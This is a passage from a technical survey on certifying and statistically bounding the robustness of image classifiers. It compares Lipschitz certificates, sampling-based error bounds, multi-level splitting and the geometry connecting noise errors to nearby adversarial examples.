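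For Lipschitz certificates, the gap between accuracy under attack and certified accuracy widens with the radius. *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) compares AutoAttack with certificates on CIFAR-10 and finds differences of up to 4.5, 9.6, 14.1 and 21.7 percentage points at $\ell_2$ radii of 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 and 1. This is expected, because the formula assumes that the margin falls at the fastest permitted rate all the way to the edge of the ball. If the real margin falls more slowly, the gap grows with distance.

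Comparing the best network of each kind gives a much larger difference. Brau and colleagues put the highest accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at 74%, for perturbations of up to 8/255 in the maximum norm. SortNet's certified accuracy at the same radius is 40.4%. The gap of about 34 points is the measured robustness that someone currently gives up by insisting on a proof. It doesn't measure the looseness of any proof, because the two networks have different designs and very different amounts of training data, and it doesn't show that provable robustness must always involve a loss of 34 points.

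### What the proof excludes, and its two costs

A deterministic certificate at radius $R$ guarantees that no perturbation of length at most $R$ changes the prediction, whatever method an adversary uses and however much the adversary knows about the network. If the original prediction is correct, the worst-case loss is 0. By the inequality in the previous section, the certificate also covers a shift followed by noise if their lengths sum to at most $R$. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, gives its guarantee only with a stated statistical confidence.

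One limitation is that a certificate gives no information about points outside the set it covers. The linear classifier is certified in the maximum norm up to 5/7 (about 0.714) and has an error at a budget of 0.72. The constant score in the cancelling example gets a radius of only 0.25 from its Lipschitz bound, but it is right at every distance. The two certificates give no way to distinguish these cases. Many ordinary changes also lie far outside the usual balls. Shifting an image of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, sideways by one pixel changes every pixel by the full 255 levels, so no certificate at 8/255 applies.

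Training a network for certification also lowers its accuracy on unaltered images. With 2 billion parameters, LipNeXt labels 57.0% of ImageNet correctly when trained for a radius of 36/255, but 41.0% when trained for a radius of 1. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, the AD-CERT network is certified on 358 of every 1,000 images, and it mislabels about 199 more of every 1,000 unaltered images than its teacher does.

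Whether that is a good exchange depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an adversary alters a share $a$ of the inputs, always within the budget, and a prediction on an altered input counts as correct only if this has been proved. The teacher's accuracy is then $73.55(1-a)$ percent, and the certified network's is at least $53.69(1-a)+35.84a$ percent. The certified network scores higher only when $a$ exceeds about 36%. If survival under AutoAttack is the measure instead, the teacher scores higher at every value of $a$, because it survives on 42.0% of images against the certified network's 36.7%. On these figures, the proof justifies the lost accuracy mainly where an error under attack does far more harm than an ordinary one, or where attacks stronger than AutoAttack are likely.

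## Measuring how often random inputs or noise cause an error

A worst-case proof covers every point in the neighbourhood, but networks that allow such a proof are considerably less accurate. If inputs are altered by chance rather than by an adversary, an operator may be able to accept rare errors. Sampling can bound the error rate for a classifier of any size, because the tester only has to run the classifier and count its errors.

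### Counting errors under stated noise

To bound the noise error rate at an input $x$, a tester first fixes the noise distribution $P$, the number of draws $N$ and an acceptable chance $\delta$ of reporting a false bound. The tester then draws $N$ independent values of the noise, runs the classifier on each noisy copy of $x$ and counts the errors, $k$. The fraction $k/N$ estimates the rate, but by luck it can fall well below the truth. The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for this. It is the rate $U$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability exactly $\delta$:

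$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{N}{i}\,U^i(1-U)^{N-i}=\delta.$$

The bound from this procedure falls below the true error rate with probability at most $\delta$. *CORE-RL* (2026) applies the same formula to reinforcement-learning policies, which choose sequences of actions, and counts each whole episode under noise as one draw.

With no errors, the formula reduces to $(1-U)^N=\delta$, so $U=1-\delta^{1/N}$. For 10,000 draws and $\delta=0.05$, this gives 0.0002995, or about 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence. The bound rises with each error:

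| Errors in 10,000 draws | Upper bound on the rate, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 4.7 |
| 3 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 17 |

For error-free runs, $U$ is close to $3/N$. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) calculates, for false alerts by a text detector, that a bound below one in a thousand takes 2,995 error-free draws. A bound of one in a million takes about three million. Neither number depends on how many pixels the image has or how large the network is. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% multiplies the number of draws by only 4.6, while making the bound ten times smaller multiplies it by ten. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an error-free run also leaves the lower bound at zero, so it can't show whether any errors exist.

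The observed fraction alone is a poor substitute for a confidence bound. Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, note that *Probabilistically Robust Learning* judged error rates by the mean of 100 draws. Observing no errors in 100 draws is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate of almost 3%. Mu and Lim also warn against using the Agresti–Coull interval, a normal approximation to the binomial, when samples are small. The warning is reasonable, but their example doesn't support it. With 2 errors in 30 draws, the approximate interval starts at 0.0153. They read this as evidence that the rate is at most 0.01, but it is evidence that the rate is above 0.01, which an exact test also supports.

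The tester has to fix $N$ in advance. If the true rate is 5 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 draws has a 0.7% chance of containing no errors. But a tester who keeps starting new runs and reports only an error-free one has about a 49% chance of getting it within 100 runs, and will then report a false bound of 3 in 10,000. If the tester decides when to stop based on the results, they need a sequential procedure. Testing many inputs creates a similar problem, because 1,000 separate bounds at 95% confidence may include 50 false ones. To have 95% confidence in all 1,000 at once, the tester sets $\delta=0.05/1000$ for each, and the same bound then takes about 33,000 error-free draws per input instead of 10,000.

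The choice of noise can matter more than the statistics, so a bound has no definite meaning unless it names the noise distribution. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 229 trained models, adds noise to CIFAR-10 images before passing them to an ordinarily trained ResNet-18, a common image network. At a nominal noise size of 0.1, the network is right on 61.7% of draws with uniform noise, 44.2% with Gaussian noise and 43.2% with Laplace noise. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) therefore learns the noise distribution from data instead of assuming one, and its estimates of robustness are more conservative.

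Some verifiers address the same question by analysing the network. *BaB-prob* (2025) uses branch and bound to decide whether a network keeps the right label with probability at least 95% under small Gaussian noise. In practice it estimates the probabilities involved by sampling, so its decision also comes with a statistical confidence level.

### Splitting a rare error into more common events

Bounding the probability of error at one in a trillion by simple random sampling would take three trillion draws without an error. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, avoid this with multi-level splitting, a technique that dates back to 1951 work on particle transmission. It uses the classifier's scores as well as its labels, because the scores show how close an input came to causing an error, which a count of errors leaves out.

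Let $s$ be the highest wrong score minus the true label's score at a noisy input, which is the margin with its sign reversed. An error occurs when $s\ge0$. Choose rising levels $L_1<L_2<\dots<L_K=0$, with $L_0=-\infty$. An input that reaches zero has passed every lower level, so

$$\Pr(s\ge0)=\prod_{k=1}^{K}\Pr\big(s\ge L_k\,\big|\,s\ge L_{k-1}\big).$$

Each factor can be large even if the product is tiny. Webb and colleagues estimate the factors as follows.

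1. Draw 10,000 noisy inputs and compute $s$ for each.
2. Set the next level at the value that the top tenth of them reach, or at zero if that value is above zero. Record the fraction at or above the level.
3. Discard the inputs below the level, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Move each copy by 1,000 small random steps, rejecting any step that would take $s$ below the level. The copies spread out over the region above it, in proportion to the noise distribution.
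5. Return to step 2, and stop once the level is zero. Multiply the recorded fractions.

If five levels each keep a tenth of the inputs and 30% of the sixth batch are errors, the estimate is $0.1^5\times0.3$, or 3 in a million. If a classifier has no errors, the levels would keep rising forever, so the tester sets a floor and reports zero once the running product drops below it. In one experiment the floor was $e^{-250}$, about $10^{-109}$.

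Step 4 runs the network about 10 million times per level. For an error rate of one in a million, that is about 50 million runs, more than the three million error-free draws the simple bound requires. For a rate of one in a trillion, it is about 110 million runs, compared with three trillion draws for the simple bound.

Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verifiers had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of the network could fail and 328 could not. Splitting found a failure for all 172 and returned a failure probability of zero for all 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws found no failures for the 8 properties where failures were rarest. A typical splitting run took about 3 seconds, compared with 3 minutes for plain sampling. Splitting also agreed with plain sampling on a network of about two million parameters,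 at noise levels where errors were common enough for plain sampling to find them.

Agreement on 500 properties of one small network is good evidence, but a returned zero is still an estimate, because splitting depends on the scores rising on the way to an error, and they may not. Suppose the noise is uniform on the line from −0.5 to 0.5 and the errors fill an interval $10^{-12}$ wide near 0.3. Everywhere else, $s$ rises gently as the noise approaches 0.5 but stays below zero. The initial draws almost certainly miss the error interval, the surviving samples gather near 0.5, and the small steps have almost no chance of landing on an error. The method then returns zero, although the true rate is $10^{-12}$.

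The Clopper–Pearson formula doesn't apply to the result either, because the copies share ancestors and so aren't independent, and because the levels depend on the same samples that the tester uses to estimate the fractions. *SCARCE* (2026) addresses this dependence with an inequality that limits how far the running estimate can rise at any level. For a safety claim, however, the main risk is an estimate that is too low. These problems don't affect an error that splitting finds, because anyone can confirm it by running the classifier on that input.

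### Errors spread evenly or concentrated on a few inputs

All these draws concern one input. A tester who also draws the input at random measures an average over both inputs and noise. *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (Zhao, 2025) calls this total statistical robustness. An average success rate of 99% does not show whether the failures are spread evenly across inputs or concentrated on a few.

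If every input fails on 1% of noise draws, a majority vote over three noisy readings reduces the failure rate to about 0.03%. But if the failures all come from 1% of inputs that always fail, taking more readings leaves the rate at 1%.

The sampling plan has to differ too. Testing 10,000 inputs with one noise draw each gives 10,000 independent trials of the combined average, and a run with no errors bounds it at 3 in 10,000. If the tester instead takes 100 draws on each of 100 inputs, the 10,000 trials are not independent. Suppose again that 1% of inputs always fail. There is a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) that all 100 inputs come from the other 99%, in which case the test shows no errors. A tester who then applies the formula to 10,000 draws will report a bound of 3 in 10,000, when the true rate is more than 30 times higher.

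In real networks, noise errors are concentrated in a small share of images. For the ordinary ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues report an average success rate of 97.64% under uniform noise of size 0.03, counting only images that it classifies correctly without noise. The average error rate is therefore 2.36%, but the rate is at most 1% for 89.82% of the images, at most 5% for 93.48%, and at most 10% for 95.04%. Even at the highest rates these limits allow, the images with error rates up to 10% would contribute only 1.24 of the 2.36 percentage points. The remaining 4.96% of images must therefore contribute at least 1.12 points, nearly half of all failures, and their error rate averages at least 22%.

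The average noise error rate and the share of inputs with a rate of at most $\kappa$ don't determine each other, but Mu and Lim derive bounds between them. The basic argument is that if this share is $q$, the average is at least $\kappa(1-q)$, because the remaining inputs all have rates above $\kappa$. The average is at most $\kappa q+(1-q)$, because the remaining inputs could fail every time. With $q=0.8982$ and $\kappa=0.01$, the average could lie anywhere between 0.1% and 11.1%.

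*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes gRoMA, a tool that accounts for this spread when reporting on a whole model. It draws inputs from one class at a time, averages their robustness scores and adds an error bound from Hoeffding's inequality. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound at 95% confidence is that the average overstates the class's true mean by at most 12 percentage points with 100 inputs, or 1.2 with 10,000. Drawing more noise samples per input doesn't tighten this bound. The averages show which classes are less robust, but they can hide a minority of less robust inputs within a class.

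Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, average the loss over a whole data set and bound that average for 95% of noise draws. This limits how much noise can raise the average loss, but a data set with a low average can still contain an input that always fails. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows how error rates vary across inputs. It runs multi-level splitting on some randomly drawn inputs, fits a linear model that predicts an input's error rate from its margins under noise, and reports a cumulative curve over all the sampled inputs. The curve is more informative than an average, but most of it depends on the accuracy of the linear fit.

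### What carries over to future inputs

Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, observe that a guarantee for particular inputs doesn't cover inputs that nobody has examined. However, if the test inputs are independent draws from the distribution that the classifier will face, the binomial bound also applies to the chance of an error on the next input drawn from that distribution.

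The training images won't do for this purpose. For the ordinary ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues find that success under noise is 6.24 percentage points higher on training images than on test images. (This gap must include misclassified images, since adding it to 97.64% would give more than 100%.)

If the input distribution changes after the test, the bound can fail without warning. Suppose a test of 10,000 inputs found no errors and gave a bound of 3 in 10,000, and later one input in 100 comes from a new camera whose pictures the classifier always gets wrong. The error rate is now at least 1%. In general, the rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance $\Lambda$ between the old and new distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same set of inputs under the two distributions. When the original bound is very small, even a tiny $\Lambda$ can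 exceed it.

### Local robustness for a stated share of inputs

The same statistics also work with a stronger test than random noise. A tester can check whether each sampled input is robust to every shift within a radius, then bound the share of inputs that are not. Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025), in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*, do this for all radii and all levels of the classifier's confidence at once, where confidence is the probability the network assigns to its own prediction.

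One method draws a large sample of inputs and records the classifier's confidence on each, along with the distance to the nearest point where the prediction changes. For any confidence $\kappa$, the promised radius is the smallest distance among sampled inputs with confidence at least $\kappa$. With the strictest settings used, fewer than 1% of inputs with confidence at least $\kappa$ have a distance smaller than this radius, provided that at least 1% of all inputs have that much confidence. This guarantee holds with 99% statistical confidence.

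This takes 989,534 samples. If the tester chose a single radius and confidence level in advance, about 53,000 clean samples would be enough for the corresponding bound under the simple binomial formula. The larger sample lets the tester choose both after seeing the data, because it very probably includes a point from every relevant group of inputs with a total probability of at least 1 in 10,000.

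The guarantee is only as strong as the local check. Blohm and colleagues used a gradient attack to measure the distance to the nearest error on their CIFAR-10 networks, the largest of which has about 9.5 million parameters. The attack can miss a nearer error, so the guarantee there covers only resistance to that attack. They obtained proven distances with auto_LiRPA, a verifier that computes linear bounds, but only on networks of up to about 1.7 million parameters. The guarantee in that case is also weaker, because it allows exceptions on 5% of the confident inputs.

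In 211 of 230 runs, the guaranteed radii were consistent with separate test images. Blohm and colleagues trace most of the 19 exceptions to particular splits of the data. Another problem is that they produced the large samples by adding Gaussian noise to a limited set of validation images, and noisy copies of one image are not independent draws from the real-world distribution. They also prove how the guarantee weakens when the distribution changes. At $\Lambda=0.001$, the permitted share of exceptions rises from 1% to 12%, and at about $\Lambda=0.005$ the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

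*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) uses a guarantee over inputs to save computation. Randomized smoothing may need 2,000 runs of the network to certify one image. The paper's method, ProxC, replaces most of these runs with a test that adds noise to the image once and approves the prediction if the network's score exceeds a threshold. ProxC limits false approvals, which are approved inputs whose prediction an adversary has changed, to a chosen share of all inputs, such as 5%.

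To set the threshold, ProxC runs the slow certificate on 200 to 500 unlabelled images. Only images that the certificate rejects can be wrongly approved, so ProxC lowers the threshold until the fast test approves as many of those as the limit allows. The limit must account for the adversary's shift. At radius 0.14 with noise of standard deviation 0.5, an event with probability 2.7% on clean inputs can reach 5% on shifted ones. The calibration rule therefore requires $(1+m)/(n+1)$ to be at most 2.7%, where $m$ is the number of wrongly approved images out of $n$. With 500 images, $m$ can be at most 12 at this radius and at most 1 at radius 0.5. At radius 0.75 the limit drops to about 0.08%, which 500 images cannot meet even with $m=0$, so ProxC has no results there unless the calibration uses many noise draws per image.

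The results for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet at radius 0.14 were as follows.

| Method | Images approved | Approved by the cheap test but not by smoothing | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | 70.1% | – | 2,000 |
| ProxC alone | 56.1% | 2.3% | 51 |
| ProxC, then smoothing on rejected images | 72.4% | 2.3% | 829 |

ProxC uses 50 of its 51 runs to choose the label. The saving is large at this small radius, but at a radius of 0.5, ProxC on its own approves 29.0% of images, compared with 54.7% for smoothing.

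The limit applies to false approvals as a share of all inputs, so with 56.1% of inputs approved, a 5% limit would permit almost 9% of approvals to be false. The limit also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and one test on another network measured 5.8% against a limit of 5%. Zargarbashi and colleagues assume that the adversary can shift each input but can't choose which inputs arrive. An adversary who can choose will submit the kind of image on which false approvals are concentrated.

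### Repeated tries and deliberate search

A low rate per try can still produce a failure soon. If each try fails independently with probability 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one failure in 10,000 tries is

$$1-(1-0.0001)^{10{,}000}\approx0.63.$$

| Failure rate per try | 100 tries | 10,000 tries | 1,000,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
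| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

Random inputs or noise can cause a failure without an adversary. Even after a test of 10,000 draws with no failures, the failure rate could be as high as the reported bound of 3 in 10,000. At that rate, the next 10,000 draws would include at least one failure with probability 95%. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 10,000 frames in under six minutes.

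How the errors are spread also matters when an adversary can only try random noise. If every image is misclassified on 1% of noise draws, an adversary who tries 100 draws on any one image has a 63% chance of causing at least one error. If instead 1% of images are misclassified on every draw, repeated tries on the same image don't help, but an adversary who can switch images has the same 63% chance of finding at least one vulnerable image among 100.

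Adversaries who can follow gradients need far fewer tries than random search, because random noise in so many colour values rarely lines up with a direction that raises the loss. The ordinary ResNet-18 was right on 97.64% of draws under uniform noise of size 0.03, and for about 90% of the images it classified correctly, random search would take at least 100 tries on average to find an error. When Zhang and colleagues attacked it with ten gradient steps, its accuracy fell to 0.01%. Webb and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their own method, saying that the distance to the nearest error may matter more than how common errors are against an effective adversary.

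## What a noise error rate says about the nearest error

Random noise spreads a change over thousands of directions, while an attack concentrates it in one. A classifier such as the ordinary ResNet-18 can therefore be right on almost every noisy copy of an image and still have an error very close to the original. The same noise error rate can imply different distances to the nearest error, depending on the shape of the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted label changes. If the boundary is flat, the distance can be calculated exactly from the error rate.

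### The distance to a flat boundary

Suppose the boundary near an image is a plane at distance $\rho$, and every point beyond it is an error. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $s$ to each of the image's $n$ coordinates. Movement parallel to the plane never causes an error, so only the component of the noise perpendicular to the plane matters. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so this component is itself Gaussian with standard deviation $s$, however large $n$ is. The noisy copy is an error when the component exceeds $\rho$. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, the noise error rate $m$ is therefore

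$$m=\Phi(-\rho/s),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \rho=-s\,\Phi^{-1}(m).$$

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, take an error rate of $m=0.01$ under noise of scale $s=0.1$. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33, the nearest error is at distance 0.23, whatever the number of dimensions $n$. The length of the noise, however, grows with $n$ and is about $s\sqrt n$. In three dimensions, a typical noise vector has length 0.17, too short to reach the boundary. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, it has length 5.5. The classifier is then right after 99% of random changes of that length, even though a chosen change of length 0.23 is enough to cause an error.

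Lowering the noise error rate moves the boundary away very slowly:

| Noise error rate at $s=0.1$ | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.13 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.23 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.37 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.70 |

A tester who knew that the boundary was flat could convert an error count into a distance. At this noise level, showing that no error lies within 0.5 would require an error rate below 3 in 10 million, which would take about ten million error-free draws to establish. With $s=0.5$, a rate below 16% would be enough, but that noise has length 28, so the boundary would have to be flat over a much larger region.

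With more than two classes, there are several planes, and a noisy copy may cross more than one. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the exact noise error rate of a linear classifier in this case, using a multivariate normal distribution to avoid counting such copies twice. However, the error rate no longer determines the exact distance to the nearest error. With ten classes there are nine planes, and at least a ninth of the misclassified copies must cross the nearest one. At $m=0.01$ and $s=0.1$, the nearest plane is therefore between 0.23 and 0.31 away.

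The choice of norm matters more. Depending on the plane's orientation, reaching it may take a change of 59 brightness levels in a single colour value or of about one level in all 3,072, so we can infer little about robustness in the maximum norm from a 1% noise error rate alone.

### The isoperimetric inequality concerns noisy copies

The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, but one theorem about Gaussian noise holds for an error region of any shape. Let $E$ be the set of errors, and let $z$ be a noisy copy of the image. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that, for every distance $t\ge0$,

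$$\Pr\big(\mathrm{dist}(z,E)\le t\big)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(m)+t/s\big).$$

The right-hand side equals the noise error rate $m$ at $t=0$ and reaches one half at $t=-s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$. So if $m$ is below one half, the *median* distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$, which is the form Ford and colleagues use. The median equals this bound when $E$ is everything beyond a plane. For $m=0.01$ and $s=0.1$, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47.

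The bound applies to the noisy copies, which lie about 5.5 away from the clean image. It is easy to misread as applying to the clean image because it has the same formula as the flat-boundary distance. Two examples, both with $s=0.1$ and $n=3{,}072$, show that the clean image can be much closer to an error than the formula suggests, or much farther away.

If the errors fill a flat layer one millionth of a unit thick, starting immediately beside the clean image, only about 4 noisy copies in a million land in it. For that rate the flat formula gives a distance of 0.45, but the true distance is zero or arbitrarily close to it. A low noise error rate therefore gives no lower bound on the distance from the clean image to an error.

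**Errors only outside a large ball.** Suppose the classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of the clean image and wrong everywhere else. The length of the noise varies little around 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 in 1% of draws, so the noise error rate is again 0.01. But the nearest error is now 5.71 from the clean image, about 25 times the earlier distance of 0.23. The theorem still holds, because a typical noisy copy is only about 0.17 from the edge of the ball. If every error were farther than 5.71 from the clean image, the error rate would be below 1%. An error rate of 0.01 therefore guarantees only that the nearest error is within about 5.71 of the clean image, whatever the shape of the error region.

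Ford and colleagues rightly conclude from the theorem that errors in noise imply small adversarial perturbations of *noisy* images. Their argument for clean images relies on experiments.

### What attacks find around clean and noisy images

Ford and colleagues tested three CIFAR-10 networks (one trained ordinarily, one on noisy images and one adversarially) and two ImageNet networks (one trained ordinarily and one on noisy images). For each test image, they found the noise scale at which the network errs on 1% of noisy copies, then used a gradient attack from the clean image to measure the distance to the nearest error. If the boundary were flat, this distance would be 2.33 times the noise scale. Most results, plotted as medians over groups of 50 images, are close to that value. The adversarially trained network deviates most, and its errors are farther away than they would be with a flat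 boundary.

The agreement is good evidence about typical images, but it can't show that individual images follow the line. The attack gives only an upper bound on the true distance to the nearest error, and its budget of 1 kept it from finding errors farther away.

Ford and colleagues' pictures of two-dimensional slices show how well the flat model works and where it can mislead. At $s=0.08$, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle". The flat model predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and an attack aimed at that label found one at 0.189. But an attack free to choose any wrong label found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance. A flat boundary that close would put 38% of noisy copies on the wrong side. They don't report the total error rate for this photograph, so the slice supports the flat model for one wrong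 label but doesn't show that the model locates the nearest error.

In the CIFAR-10 slice, the attack found an error at a distance of 0.159, and the printed prediction is 0.081. However, the printed error rate of 0.21% at $s=0.04$ would give 0.11. A rate of 2.1% would give 0.081, so the decimal point is probably misplaced. Both predictions are somewhat smaller than the distance the attack found.

In a separate experiment, Ford and colleagues estimated the distance that the theorem bounds, from noisy copies to the nearest error. They drew 1,000 noisy copies of each image, attacked every copy with 200 gradient steps and took the median distance to the errors they found. For all five networks, this median was close to the theorem's maximum. If the attacks found the nearest errors, changing the shape of the error region could hardly move errors farther from the noisy copies. Moving them much farther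 would require a lower noise error rate.

One network they examined is an exception to the pattern. Adversarial training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had made it robust to small changes in the maximum norm. Yet under Gaussian noise with $s=0.3$ it classified only 78.2% of images correctly, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It appears to round each pixel to black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones. Like the classifier with errors only outside a ball, it keeps errors away from the clean image but does not make them rare under noise.

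Ford and colleagues also suggest that robustness to attacks and to image corruptions should improve together. The evidence for this is weaker for corruptions other than noise. At the most severe level of contrast loss, their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 55.3% of images correctly, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary network. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, compared attacks with common perturbations such as blur and rotation and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) raises a different objection, that deriving nearby errors from errors in noise leaves the errors in noise unexplained.

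A later experiment reverses the procedure, starting from an error that an attack has found and asking whether noise would reveal it. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, draw noise uniformly from a ball of radius $\delta$ and prove that the chance of crossing a flat boundary at distance $\rho$ is at most

$$\tfrac12\left(1-\frac{\rho^2}{\delta^2}\right)^{n/2}.$$

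For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball ten times as wide as the distance to the boundary, this is about 1 in 10 million. The CIFAR-10 figures are medians over networks that each separate two classes. The researchers then made 2,000 random draws around each image on which the attack had succeeded.

| Network | Test images the attack broke | Share of those that noise also broke, in a ball up to 5 times as large | Up to 10 times as large |
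|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 90.0% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |

Random noise is a poor way to find these errors, especially on large images, but it does far better than the flat model predicts. The model gives each draw a 1 in 10 million chance of causing an error, so 2,000 draws should expose an error in about one CIFAR-10 image in 5,000. They exposed one in two out of five images. One explanation is that the attack missed nearer errors. If the true distance were half the recorded one, 2,000 draws would almost certainly find an error. For the ImageNet images that were misclassified under noise, the recorded distance would have to be about ten times too large, which the panda photograph shows is possible. The other explanation is that the boundary bends towards the image. These results don't distinguish between the two.

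### Curvature and noise confined to a subspace

Curving the boundary very slightly can greatly change the noise error rate without moving the nearest error, because noise moves the image so far parallel to the boundary. With a flat boundary at distance 0.23 and noise of length 5.5, the noise error rate is 1%. A sphere of radius 66, about 280 times the distance to the nearest error, is nearly flat close to the image. Yet replacing the plane with this sphere raises the rate to about 50% if the sphere curves around the image, and lowers it to about 2 in a million if it curves away.

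Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, worked out how much curvature the flat picture tolerates. They studied an adversary who may choose any change within a random subspace of $k$ dimensions. With $k=n$, this is the ordinary worst case, and with $k=1$, the adversary can only move along one random line. For a flat boundary, only the part of the perpendicular direction that lies in the subspace helps, and a random subspace contains about $\sqrt{k/n}$ of its length. The nearest error within the subspace is therefore about

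$$\sqrt{n/k}\;\rho$$

away. For a single random line, the factor is about $\sqrt n$, although it varies widely from line to line. Fawzi and colleagues had proved a gap of this order between random and worst-case changes for linear classifiers in their 2015 paper with the bright-line images. An adversary limited to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long as the shortest one, which may still be too small to see.

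The extension to curved boundaries uses the largest ball that touches the boundary at a point while staying on one side of it. The curvature is the inverse of the smallest such radius over all points and both sides, so it measures how sharply the boundary bends. The factor still holds, up to constants, if the curvature times $\rho$ is at most about $0.2\,k/n$. For a subspace with 1% of the dimensions, this condition requires the smallest radius to be at least 500 times the distance to the nearest error. The condition applies to the boundary between each pair of classes, so the corners where three classes meet don't violate it.

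They tested this prediction on four networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each network. The ratio of the distance a search found to the predicted distance averaged between 1.00 and 1.10 for every subspace size down to 1% of the dimensions. They didn't measure the boundaries' curvature, which is hard to estimate in so many dimensions, but plotted slices in which the boundaries look nearly flat. The ratios are stronger evidence than the slices, but they concern an adversary's search, not the noise error rate, and they are averages over images.

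Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues repeated the test with other networks, including a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023). They varied the budget $\varepsilon$ and the subspace, and recorded how often attacks succeeded. For a subspace of dimension $k$ in an input space of dimension $n$, the success rate in the Euclidean norm depends almost entirely on $\varepsilon\sqrt{k/n}$, as a linear model predicts. In the maximum norm, it depends on $\varepsilon k/n$, so an adversary who controls a random 1% of colour values needs 100 times the budget to succeed as often as one who controls them all. They note that real adversaries usually choose their subspace carefully and can do better than random ones, and that they tested only image classifiers.

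### The concentric spheres and real images

The tester knows the exact distribution of the noise added to a single image, so the isoperimetric inequality applies. A similar argument about the inputs themselves requires knowing their distribution too. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) uses a data set built so that this distribution is known. Each input is a random point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must say which sphere the point is on. The error rate here is an average over inputs, with no noise added.

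A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no errors on 20 million new ones. Yet a gradient attack confined to the inner sphere found errors at a mean distance of 0.18. This is very close for this data set, since the nearest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues prove that this follows from the geometry of the sphere, whatever the classifier. If it errs on a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

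$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}.$$

For a given error rate, the errors are farthest on average from a random point when they form a single cap around a pole. But most of a high-dimensional sphere's surface lies close to its equator, so even a cap covering 1% of a 500-dimensional sphere starts only about 0.10 from the equator. Ten million error-free samples on the inner sphere still allow an error rate of 3 in 10 million at 95% confidence. At that rate the mean distance to the nearest error can be at most 0.22, so a mean distance of 0.18 is unsurprising.

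On this data set, the only way to push errors much farther away is to make them rarer. Removing them completely is possible, since a simpler network with quadratic units learned a perfect boundary from unlimited training data. Trained on a million points instead, that network made no errors on 20 million samples, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes. The paper gives its estimated error rate as $10^{-20}$ in the text and $10^{-11}$ in a figure caption, both too low for simple random sampling to detect.

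Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the result carries over unchanged to real images, and their calculation on MNIST supports the doubt. The spheres extend equally in all directions, but images of digits vary mostly along a few. The researchers placed a plane across the direction of greatest variation to construct an error region that contains 1% of the images. The mean distance from an image to this region was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at a mean distance of only 1.3, so the error rate alone does not explain why its errors were so close.

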